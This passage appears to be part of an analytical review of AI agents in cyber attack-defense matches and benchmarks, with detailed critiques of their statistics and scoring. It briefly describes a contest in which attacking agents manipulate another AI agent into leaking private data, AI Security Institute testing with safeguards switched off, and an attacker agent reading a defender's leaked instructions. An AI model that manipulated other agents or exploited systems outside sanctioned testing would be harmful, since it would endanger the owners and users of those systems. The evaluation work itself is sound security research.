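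Anthropic (2026) was still worried in October, when it launched a program to help defenders. It wrote that partners in an earlier project had found many vulnerabilities, but that this had not reduced cyber risk enough and that finding flaws had become easier than ever. This is evidence about repairing software across many organizations and has little to do with defending one network for a weekend.

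Newer models have come out since the last of these entries. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for testing attackers. No team of agents from that generation has a published CCDC placing, so it is unknown whether newer models have improved as much at defense.

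## Judging matches between different AI models

Both teams in the Hack The Box matches ran Claude Sonnet 4, so Balassone and colleagues could compare attacking with defending but not one model with another. Nearly all the published matches between different models or agent designs come from Alias Robotics, which trains its own security models. Its researchers usually pick the opponents, run the matches and write up the results. That is a good reason to check how they arrived at each headline figure, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Some of the results are unflattering to the company's own model, and those are easier to believe.

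### One match on each machine

In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues set their company's model alias1 against OpenAI's GPT-5, and then against Claude Sonnet 4. Each pair played one 20-minute match on each of ten machines, and the paper reports no repeats. Every team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent in CAI, so both sides used the same software. A team's two agents shared a context, so each could use what the other had found.

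| alias1 against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Neither result shows that one model is better. If alias1 and GPT-5 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4–2 would still occur about two-thirds of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 never met, so the matches don't show which of them is better. Alias1 beat Sonnet 4 on the machines Devops and Fortress but lost to GPT-5 on both. GPT-5 may be the stronger opponent on those machines, but results can change from run to run, as they did on three of the four machines that appeared twice on Hack The Box.

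The scoring leaves it unclear how teams won. Flags earned the same 100 and 200 points as on Hack The Box. The organizers' server checked each service every minute and gave 13 points if it passed. It took away 5 points if the service was down or only partly working, and 10 if a flag was missing or altered. A team that did nothing could earn 260 points in 20 minutes if its service kept working. A team scored 18 points less on a check that found its service down than on one it passed, so six such checks made a bigger difference than a stolen user flag.

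The paper's text and tables don't split the scores into attack and defense points, so a reader would have to work out the split from timelines that mark captured flags and failed checks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues report that these timelines show little offensive success and frequent service failures, so availability probably decided many of the matches. Yet they describe GPT-5's four wins as evidence of slightly better exploitation, which total points alone can't show. They also write that Claude Sonnet 4 failed on every machine above the "easy" level, although it beat alias1 on Securevault, a machine they rate as hard. If both statements are right, Sonnet 4 won there by keeping its service running better than alias1 did.

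Alias Robotics, which developed alias1, built all ten machines. This could favor alias1, because its developers know what kinds of vulnerabilities the machines contain, though alias1's record suggests that it gained little from this. The company also published the techniques needed to attack each machine, so other researchers could check whether a defender fixed the right flaws, which nobody could do on Hack The Box.

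Alias Robotics is more confident in its marketing, claiming on its web page *Attack & Defense CTF Benchmarks* that alias1 has significantly higher success rates in attack and defense than models "like GPT-4o and Claude 3.5". Those models are older than the two that alias1 faced in the ten-machine test.

### When the model and the software both change

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also played CAI, running alias1, against Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own model. The matches used the two easiest machines, Cowsay and Pingpong, and each team had to look after both for 20 minutes. The paper reports that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many points as the next best agent.

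That ratio compares CAI's best scores from four matches, 751 points in total, with what each rival scored in its only match. The average shares are a fairer comparison. Claude Code and Codex each took 42.6% of the points in their matches against CAI, leaving CAI with 57.4%, a lead of about 1.35 to 1.

The 2.6 ratio also implies that the next best agent scored fewer than 290 points. An idle agent whose two services stayed up for 20 minutes would have scored 520. The next best agent's services must therefore have failed many checks, unless the match ended early, which the rules allow when one team captures all of its opponent's root flags. CAI's best scores on the two machines, 347 and 404, are above the 260 points that availability could provide on each, so it stole flags on both.

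The paper's main results table appears to contain a copying error. It lists Claude Code's record as 20% wins, 50% ties and 30% losses, which is impossible for one match on two machines. Those percentages are the same as Claude Sonnet 4's record over ten matches against alias1.

These matches can't separate the effect of a model from that of the software around it, because each rival differed from CAI in both. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that the software plays a critical role. They may well be right, but a clean test would be to run the same model inside CAI and then inside Claude Code. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), which reviews agents built for hacking contests, puts more weight on the model. It concludes that better software for managing context helps, but the remaining gap increasingly reflects the model's reasoning.

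### What game-theory guidance does

*A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) adds a system to CAI that gives its agents strategic advice while they work.

A language model reads the agent's log and draws an attack graph, a map with a point for each thing the agent has found, such as a database or a vulnerability, and lines for the steps an attacker could take between them. A program then treats the map as a game in which the attacker chooses a route and the defender chooses which points to inspect. It calculates the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could gain by changing only its own. In the paper's example, the defender should put 67% of its effort into one point, 33% into another and none into the rest.

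Finally, a language model turns the calculation into written advice, which the software inserts into the agent's standing instructions. The cycle repeats every five interactions, or about 80 tool uses.

The numbers on the map are not measured chances of success. Each is a weighted average of three scores, for messages, text processed and cost. The message score is

1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)

where *m* is the number of messages between a point and the next vulnerable one, and *J* is the number of messages in the whole log. A step that took 11 messages in a log of 101 scores 0.9. The equilibrium therefore depends on how much work one agent happened to spend on each step. In the example, the program calculates that the attacker will succeed 3.53% of the time, but nobody tested how often attackers succeed on that route. The advice may still help by reminding an agent of its most promising leads.

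### How many matches are behind "2 to 1"

To test the guidance, the researchers used Cowsay and Pingpong again. Every agent ran alias1, so the teams differed only in their guidance and in whether teammates shared information. According to the paper's summary, the best guided team beat unguided teams roughly 2 to 1, and beat teams whose two agents received separate guidance 3.7 to 1.

The paper reports percentages instead of counts, and reports that each pair of teams played 25 matches. Results from 25 matches would all be multiples of 4%, but the published figures are not. They fit totals of 17 to 22 matches, which give the following counts of wins, ties and losses for the first team named.

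| Teams | Cowsay | Pingpong |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker guided, against unguided | 7–5–9 | 4–12–5 |
| Defender guided, against unguided | 12–3–6 | 5–12–3 |
| Both guided separately, against unguided | 9–4–4 | 3–12–7 |
| Both guided with a shared map, against unguided | 8–6–7 | 11–4–6 |
| Both guided with a shared map, against both guided separately | 11–6–3 | 9–9–3 |

The "2 to 1" comes from Pingpong alone, where the shared-map team won 11 matches and lost 6, or 1.8 wins per loss. The 95% interval for its share of decided matches is 41% to 83%, or 0.7 to 4.8 wins per loss, so it includes a losing record. On Cowsay the same team won 8 and lost 7. Over both machines it won 19 and lost 13, about 1.5 wins per loss, with an interval of 0.7 to 2.9.

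Leaving out ties also makes the lead sound larger. The shared-map team won 52% of its Pingpong matches against unguided teams, but readers could take "2 to 1" to mean that it won two thirds.

The 3.7 to 1 result is better supported. It comes from Cowsay, but the shared-map team also did well on Pingpong, and its combined record against separately guided teams was 20–6. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and the interval for the win ratio runs from about 1.4 to 1 to 8 to 1. Both teams had guidance, so the result is evidence that an attacker and a defender do better when they share what they know, but it provides little evidence about whether game theory helps.

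Sharing a context may also explain some of the guided teams' lead over unguided teams. The paper doesn't specify whether unguided teammates shared one. If they didn't, the teams differed in both guidance and context sharing. Guided teams also received extra model calls to draw the maps and write the advice, though the paper describes the budgets as identical. A fairer comparison would have given unguided teams a shared context and the same number of extra calls to write ordinary summaries of the log.

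The researchers call the shared-map team their best design. It had a 19–13 record against unguided opponents, but guiding only the defender produced a slightly better record of 17–9 against the same opponents. The two designs never played each other. Guiding only the attacker produced a losing record of 11–14. The researchers suspect that guided attackers became fixated on routes that were no longer open.

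The 17–9 record could be luck (p = 0.17), so it doesn't show that strategic advice helps defenders more than attackers. The paper reports only who won, not the flags or availability points, so readers can't tell whether guided defenders patched more vulnerabilities or broke fewer services.

Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) repeat both ratios in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* without giving the number of matches. They conclude that guided agents show "reasoning capabilities that exceed humans", although no human played in these matches. Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, and they present the guidance as the latest of three steps toward machines that surpass the best human hackers.

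### One attacker, two defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack simulated company networks defended by either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller Alias Robotics model. This was not an attack-defense competition, because neither side both attacked and defended. Keeping the attacker the same is still a good way to compare two defenders.

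With no defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 flags on a network of 30 machines. When a single defending agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network, whichever model defended. The researchers report this as 100% success for the defender.

On the larger network, however, the defenders had set firewalls to refuse connections by default, which made every server unreachable. The study counted flags but did not check whether the servers still worked for ordinary users, so these results don't count as operational defense. They also can't show which model defends better, since both got a perfect score.

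The defenders' other success rates also need a baseline. Protecting one database on the larger network had a success rate of 33% because the attacker missed ten of the 30 flags, but the attacker also missed ten when there was no defender.

CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and government clients, supplied two more complex networks, and some of its staff co-wrote the study. On these networks, the study counted the machines that the attacker gained full control of.

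| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 machines in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | 16 in about 48 h, over several sessions | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

The defenders had maps of the network, administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start, none of which the attacker had. The attacker's time also varied. On the second network, with no defender, it took 16 machines in about 48 hours and three in one session of just over four hours. A fall from three to zero is a fairer measure of alias2-mini's effect than one from 16 to zero.

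Even that small difference probably had little to do with alias2-mini. It put its firewall rules on its own computer instead of the network's firewalls and never detected the attacker. The researchers credit the network's existing protections, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. They still conclude that smaller models that customers can run on their own premises can be competent defenders, which favors their company because it offers such a model. They also report alias2-mini's failures in detail, including that it captured none of 164 flags when it attacked.

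On the first network, alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 in about two hours. Four hours in, alias2-mini locked itself out by disabling password logins before setting up another way to connect. Opus 4.6 changed all the passwords for the company's central login system but left the factory password on the monitoring software, which had recorded the password-change commands. The attacker logged in to the monitoring software, read a new administrator password and took over the login system. A test that only counted changed passwords would have scored this as good defense.

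Poor isolation between the two sides can also decide a match. In one early run, both agents worked from the same computer. The attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords, and used them to get past its defenses. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

Another group's contest, Security Arena, avoids some of these problems but involves a different kind of attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes how its attacking agents try to manipulate another AI agent into mistakes such as leaking private data. Outside participants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, which all had to run on the same open model, so the contest compared the software around the model. In a separate baseline test, the organizers ran 50 battles in each of 21 scenarios. Attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of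 the time in nine. If hacking matches vary as much from one machine to another, a ranking based only on Cowsay and Pingpong could easily change with two different machines.

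## Comparing with patching and exploiting tests that have no live opponent

In a live match, an agent's result depends on its opponent, the clock and the organizers' checks as well as its own skill. Several research groups have tested agents on patching and exploiting with no opponent. If agents still patch more often than they exploit in those tests, the gap on Hack The Box (54% against 28%) is less likely to come from match conditions.

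### BountyBench's three tasks

The claim that leading agents are notably better at patching than exploiting comes from a benchmark of this kind. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real open-source systems. Each came from a bug bounty program, in which organizations pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers turned every vulnerability into three tasks:

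- **Detect:** The agent gets the source code and a running copy of the system, with no hint about the flaw. It must write an attack that works on the current version and fails on a repaired one.
- **Exploit:** The agent also gets a description of one flaw and the script that will judge its attack. It must write an attack that passes.
- **Patch:** The agent gets the description and edits the code. The researchers then run the system's normal tests and their own attack. The patch succeeds if the tests pass and the attack fails.

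One of the systems, Lunary, let any user delete another organization's projects because the code never checked who owned them. A successful Exploit run logged in as one user and deleted another user's project. A successful Patch run added one condition to the line that performs the deletion.

The researchers gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. Three used commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The other five ran inside simple software that the researchers wrote.

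| Software | Model | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Codex | o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex | o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom | o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Custom | GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |

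The three coding products patched about 90% of the flaws and exploited between 32.5% and 57.5%. The five custom agents patched 48% and exploited 47.5% on average, and three of them exploited more often than they patched.

OpenAI's o3 appears in both groups. It patched 55 percentage points more of the flaws in Codex than in the custom software, but exploited only 10 points more. The gap between patching and exploiting therefore depends on more than the model. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that coding products' tools for reading and editing files help with patching but not necessarily with exploiting. The custom agents had to type raw commands and could call the model at most 50 times.

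Refusals may also have widened the gap. With o3, Codex refused 14.1% of the time, compared with 0.37% for the custom agent. A model is more likely to refuse to write an attack than a repair, so refusals probably lowered Codex's Exploit score more than its Patch score.

These results count against Balassone and colleagues' idea that the design of language models suits defenders. If it did, agents should patch better than they exploit whatever software surrounds the model, but the custom agents show almost no gap. Hack The Box defenders could also read the source code, but that can't fully explain why they did better, because BountyBench gave the code to attackers too and the coding products still patched more than they exploited.

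### Patching a flaw that someone else found

The Patch task skips the hardest part, which is finding the vulnerability. No agent scored above 12.5% on Detect, and two scored zero. When the researchers told agents only the general category of the flaw, the total bounty value of the vulnerabilities they detected almost doubled, from $9,700 to $18,705.

EVMBench, a benchmark for smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), led to a similar conclusion. It also has separate tasks for detecting, patching and exploiting vulnerabilities, and covers 120 of them. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the original study concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck".

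Defenders on Hack The Box had to find flaws themselves. Those that found one patched something 89% of the time, almost the same as the coding products' Patch scores. The similarity may be a coincidence, since nobody confirmed that the Hack The Box patches worked, but it fits the idea that a coding agent can usually produce some repair once it knows where the flaw is.

The claim that agents patch better than they exploit is therefore most useful when the flaws are already known. It matters much more to a company with a backlog of reported vulnerabilities than to one that doesn't know what is wrong with its software.

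### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's contest did require systems to find the flaws first. The final, in August 2025, ran for about 143 hours. Seven autonomous systems searched real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted vulnerabilities. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

Together the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, three times the length of a whole match on Hack The Box. The projects were also far larger, with up to 4.9 million lines of code according to *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026).

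DARPA originally said that the final had 70 planted flaws, of which the teams found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organizers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the percentages to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws. The corrected article describes it as a share of the flaws that teams had identified, but that share would be 80% (43 of 54).

DARPA reports a 37% discovery rate and a 25% patch rate for the 2024 semifinal. If both are shares of all the planted flaws, teams patched about two thirds of what they found in 2024 and four fifths in the 2025 final. Better systems only partly explain the rise. In the semifinal, a team could score a patch only for a flaw it had proved itself. In the final, organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs, which helped systems better at repairing flaws than finding them. The final also included only the seven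 best teams.

These figures combine the teams' results, so a flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it. Each system on its own may have found well under 86%.

### Why 54 found and 43 patched is not an attack-defense comparison

To prove a flaw in the contest, a system submitted an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. A crash shows that an outsider can disrupt the program. To break in, an attacker has to turn that disruption into control, such as the ability to run commands or read a secret, which can take much more work or prove impossible. On Hack The Box, a crash would not have counted as initial access. Because the contest did not measure break-ins, its numbers do not show that AI is better at attacking than at repairing, which would be the opposite of BountyBench's result for coding products.

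The 43 patches would also probably have been fewer than the 54 finds even if the systems had been very good at patching, because every patch started from a flaw that a system had found or suspected. Most started from an input that triggered the flaw, since the crash report helped to show where the problem was. Three of the seven systems sometimes tried to repair suspected flaws that they couldn't trigger, but they limited the number of these patches and held them back for part of each challenge. One system waited at least 45 minutes, another until half the time had passed, and the third until 30 minutes before the deadline. In the program shadowsocks, three systems fixed flaws that they had not proved, because the same mistake recurred throughout one long function.

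The scores are an even weaker measure of skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to whether their systems kept running. Two strong systems stalled partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. When the researchers tested simple methods on the same 63 flaws, conventional fuzzing alone found 34. So a system could have missed a flaw because its disk was full rather than because the flaw was too hard to find.

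The systems in the contest also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12, a smaller share than for the planted flaws. DARPA had earlier announced 18 found and 11 patched. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 80% figure may not carry over to ordinary software.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Members of the winning team later used the 63 planted flaws to test ordinary coding agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of four agent products and five models available in February 2026. Each agent received the code, an input that crashed the program, and the crash log. It had three attempts to write a patch and saw the error messages after each failure.

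Software first checked that each patch compiled, passed the project's own tests and stopped the crash. The researchers then read all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. The best setup fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%). In every setup, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

The most common problem was patches that stopped the crash but changed how the program behaved for ordinary users. For example, several agents added a sensible check for missing data, but also an early exit that skipped the rest of the function. Others treated the symptom, such as by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was a miscalculated length. When patching a flaw in Wireshark, a network analysis program, many agents still trusted a length that the attacker could set.

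Nobody reviewed the repairs on Hack The Box, so some of the 25 deployments that counted as patching would probably have failed a review like Team Atlanta's.

BountyBench's Patch scores may be too high for the same reason, because its checks were also automatic. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 63 flaws, and 20 of the 53 patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. The same product and model scored 87.5% on BountyBench's Patch task. If the same share of those patches were wrong, the true rate would be about 54%, slightly below its Exploit score of 57.5%. This calculation is rough, because the two tests use different kinds of flaws and BountyBench's checks may have caught more mistakes. But it shows that a 30-point gap could easily shrink under a stricter review. Attack scores are harder to inflate, because the attack has to work.

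Agents may also remember published fixes. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, an older test of repairs to C and C++ code, but warns that the model may have memorized the official patches, because the vulnerabilities are public. It also warns that stopping one known attack doesn't prove that a repair is sound.

Team Atlanta found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of product, which seems to contradict BountyBench. This is probably because all four products in the 2026 test were full coding agents with similar tools, whereas BountyBench compared such products with a bare-bones alternative. Each setup also ran only once, so differences of a few patches could be due to chance.

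Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws, and the best setup a year later correctly patched about 45 of them. This is one of the few direct measurements of progress in repair, although the agents already had the crash for each flaw.

### How far attack skill has moved

Since the Hack The Box matches, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested newer models on simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than Sonnet 4, completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts. By May, according to AISI, a newer version had finished it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range,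 Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no route that the designers had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

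| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not necessarily get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The earlier ranges also began after the attacker had gained access to the network, so they left out the step that Balassone and colleagues counted as a successful attack.

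Part of the jump from no solutions to a perfect record comes from the long series of steps an attacker has to complete on such ranges, which lets a small gain in reliability make a large difference to the final result. Suppose an agent has to complete 32 steps and cannot recover from a failure. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it will finish about 3% of attempts. At 98% per step it will finish about 52%, and at 99% about 72%. Real agents can retry and choose other routes, but a moderate improvement in skill can still produce a sudden jump in complete solutions.

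Other measurements also show rapid progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would have grown about fourteenfold in the 18 months after the Hack The Box matches. Newer models were already ahead of that trend by May 2026.

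*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested the model on real software with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks it succeeded 30% of the time, up from 15%.

### An equally recent test of defense

The closest defensive counterpart is *CWE-bench*, which the company Collinear AI published in November 2026. Its researchers created 250 tasks by inserting new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the threats to the system, but is not told the type, location or number of flaws. It has one hour to find and repair them. The repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the software still works.

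Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of the tasks on a single attempt and 79.2% at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% and 72.8% on the same measures, respectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% on a single attempt, at about four cents each. These are strong results for a test that includes finding the flaws, which the BountyBench agents of 2025 could hardly do, but the two tests are not directly comparable because BountyBench's Detect task required a working attack.

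GPT-6 Astra scored 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy, which tests attacks, and 64.2% on CWE-bench, which tests repairs. These scores don't show that it attacks better than it defends, because the test conditions differed. Its median attack took almost 43 hours and cost $429, while each repair attempt had a one-hour limit and cost $3.87 on average. An attacker on Zero Energy needed only one working route, while an agent on CWE-bench had to repair every vulnerable place in the code. AISI had also disabled the model's safeguards, whereas CWE-bench counted a refusal as a failure.

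CWE-bench also has no exploiting task and includes no model from the period of the Hack The Box matches. It shows that defensive skill is now considerable, but not how fast that skill has grown or whether it has kept up with offensive skill.

### The age of the live evidence

| Live evidence | When | Models |
|---|---|---|
| College cyber defense, first season | February–March 2025 | Claude, Sonnet 3.7 at best |
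| Hack The Box matches | May–June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Alias Robotics' ten-machine matches | 2025 | alias1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| College cyber defense, second season | March–April 2026 | A Claude Opus model |
| Defended company networks | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, alias2-mini |

The models in this table all predate GPT-6 Astra, and most of the statistics come from attack-defense matches that used 2025 models, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. A company that assumed attackers would still get in only 28% of the time in late 2026 would probably underestimate its risk, at least on machines as easy as those on Hack The Box.

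Some of the 2025 findings depend more on the scoring than on the model. Under the same rules, it will still be easier to score points by patching than by breaking in, and a team that does nothing will still do well against an opponent that can't break in.

The effect on the gap itself is harder to predict. Better attackers would get in more often, but better defenders would find more flaws and break fewer services. On Hack The Box, 33 of 46 attacks failed, so attackers had far more room to improve than defenders, who patched almost everything they detected. But those defenders also had room to improve, since they detected nothing in 18 deployments, and CWE-bench results suggest that current agents are much better at finding flaws without help. If both sides could find the easy flaws within minutes, the result might depend mainly on who acted first.
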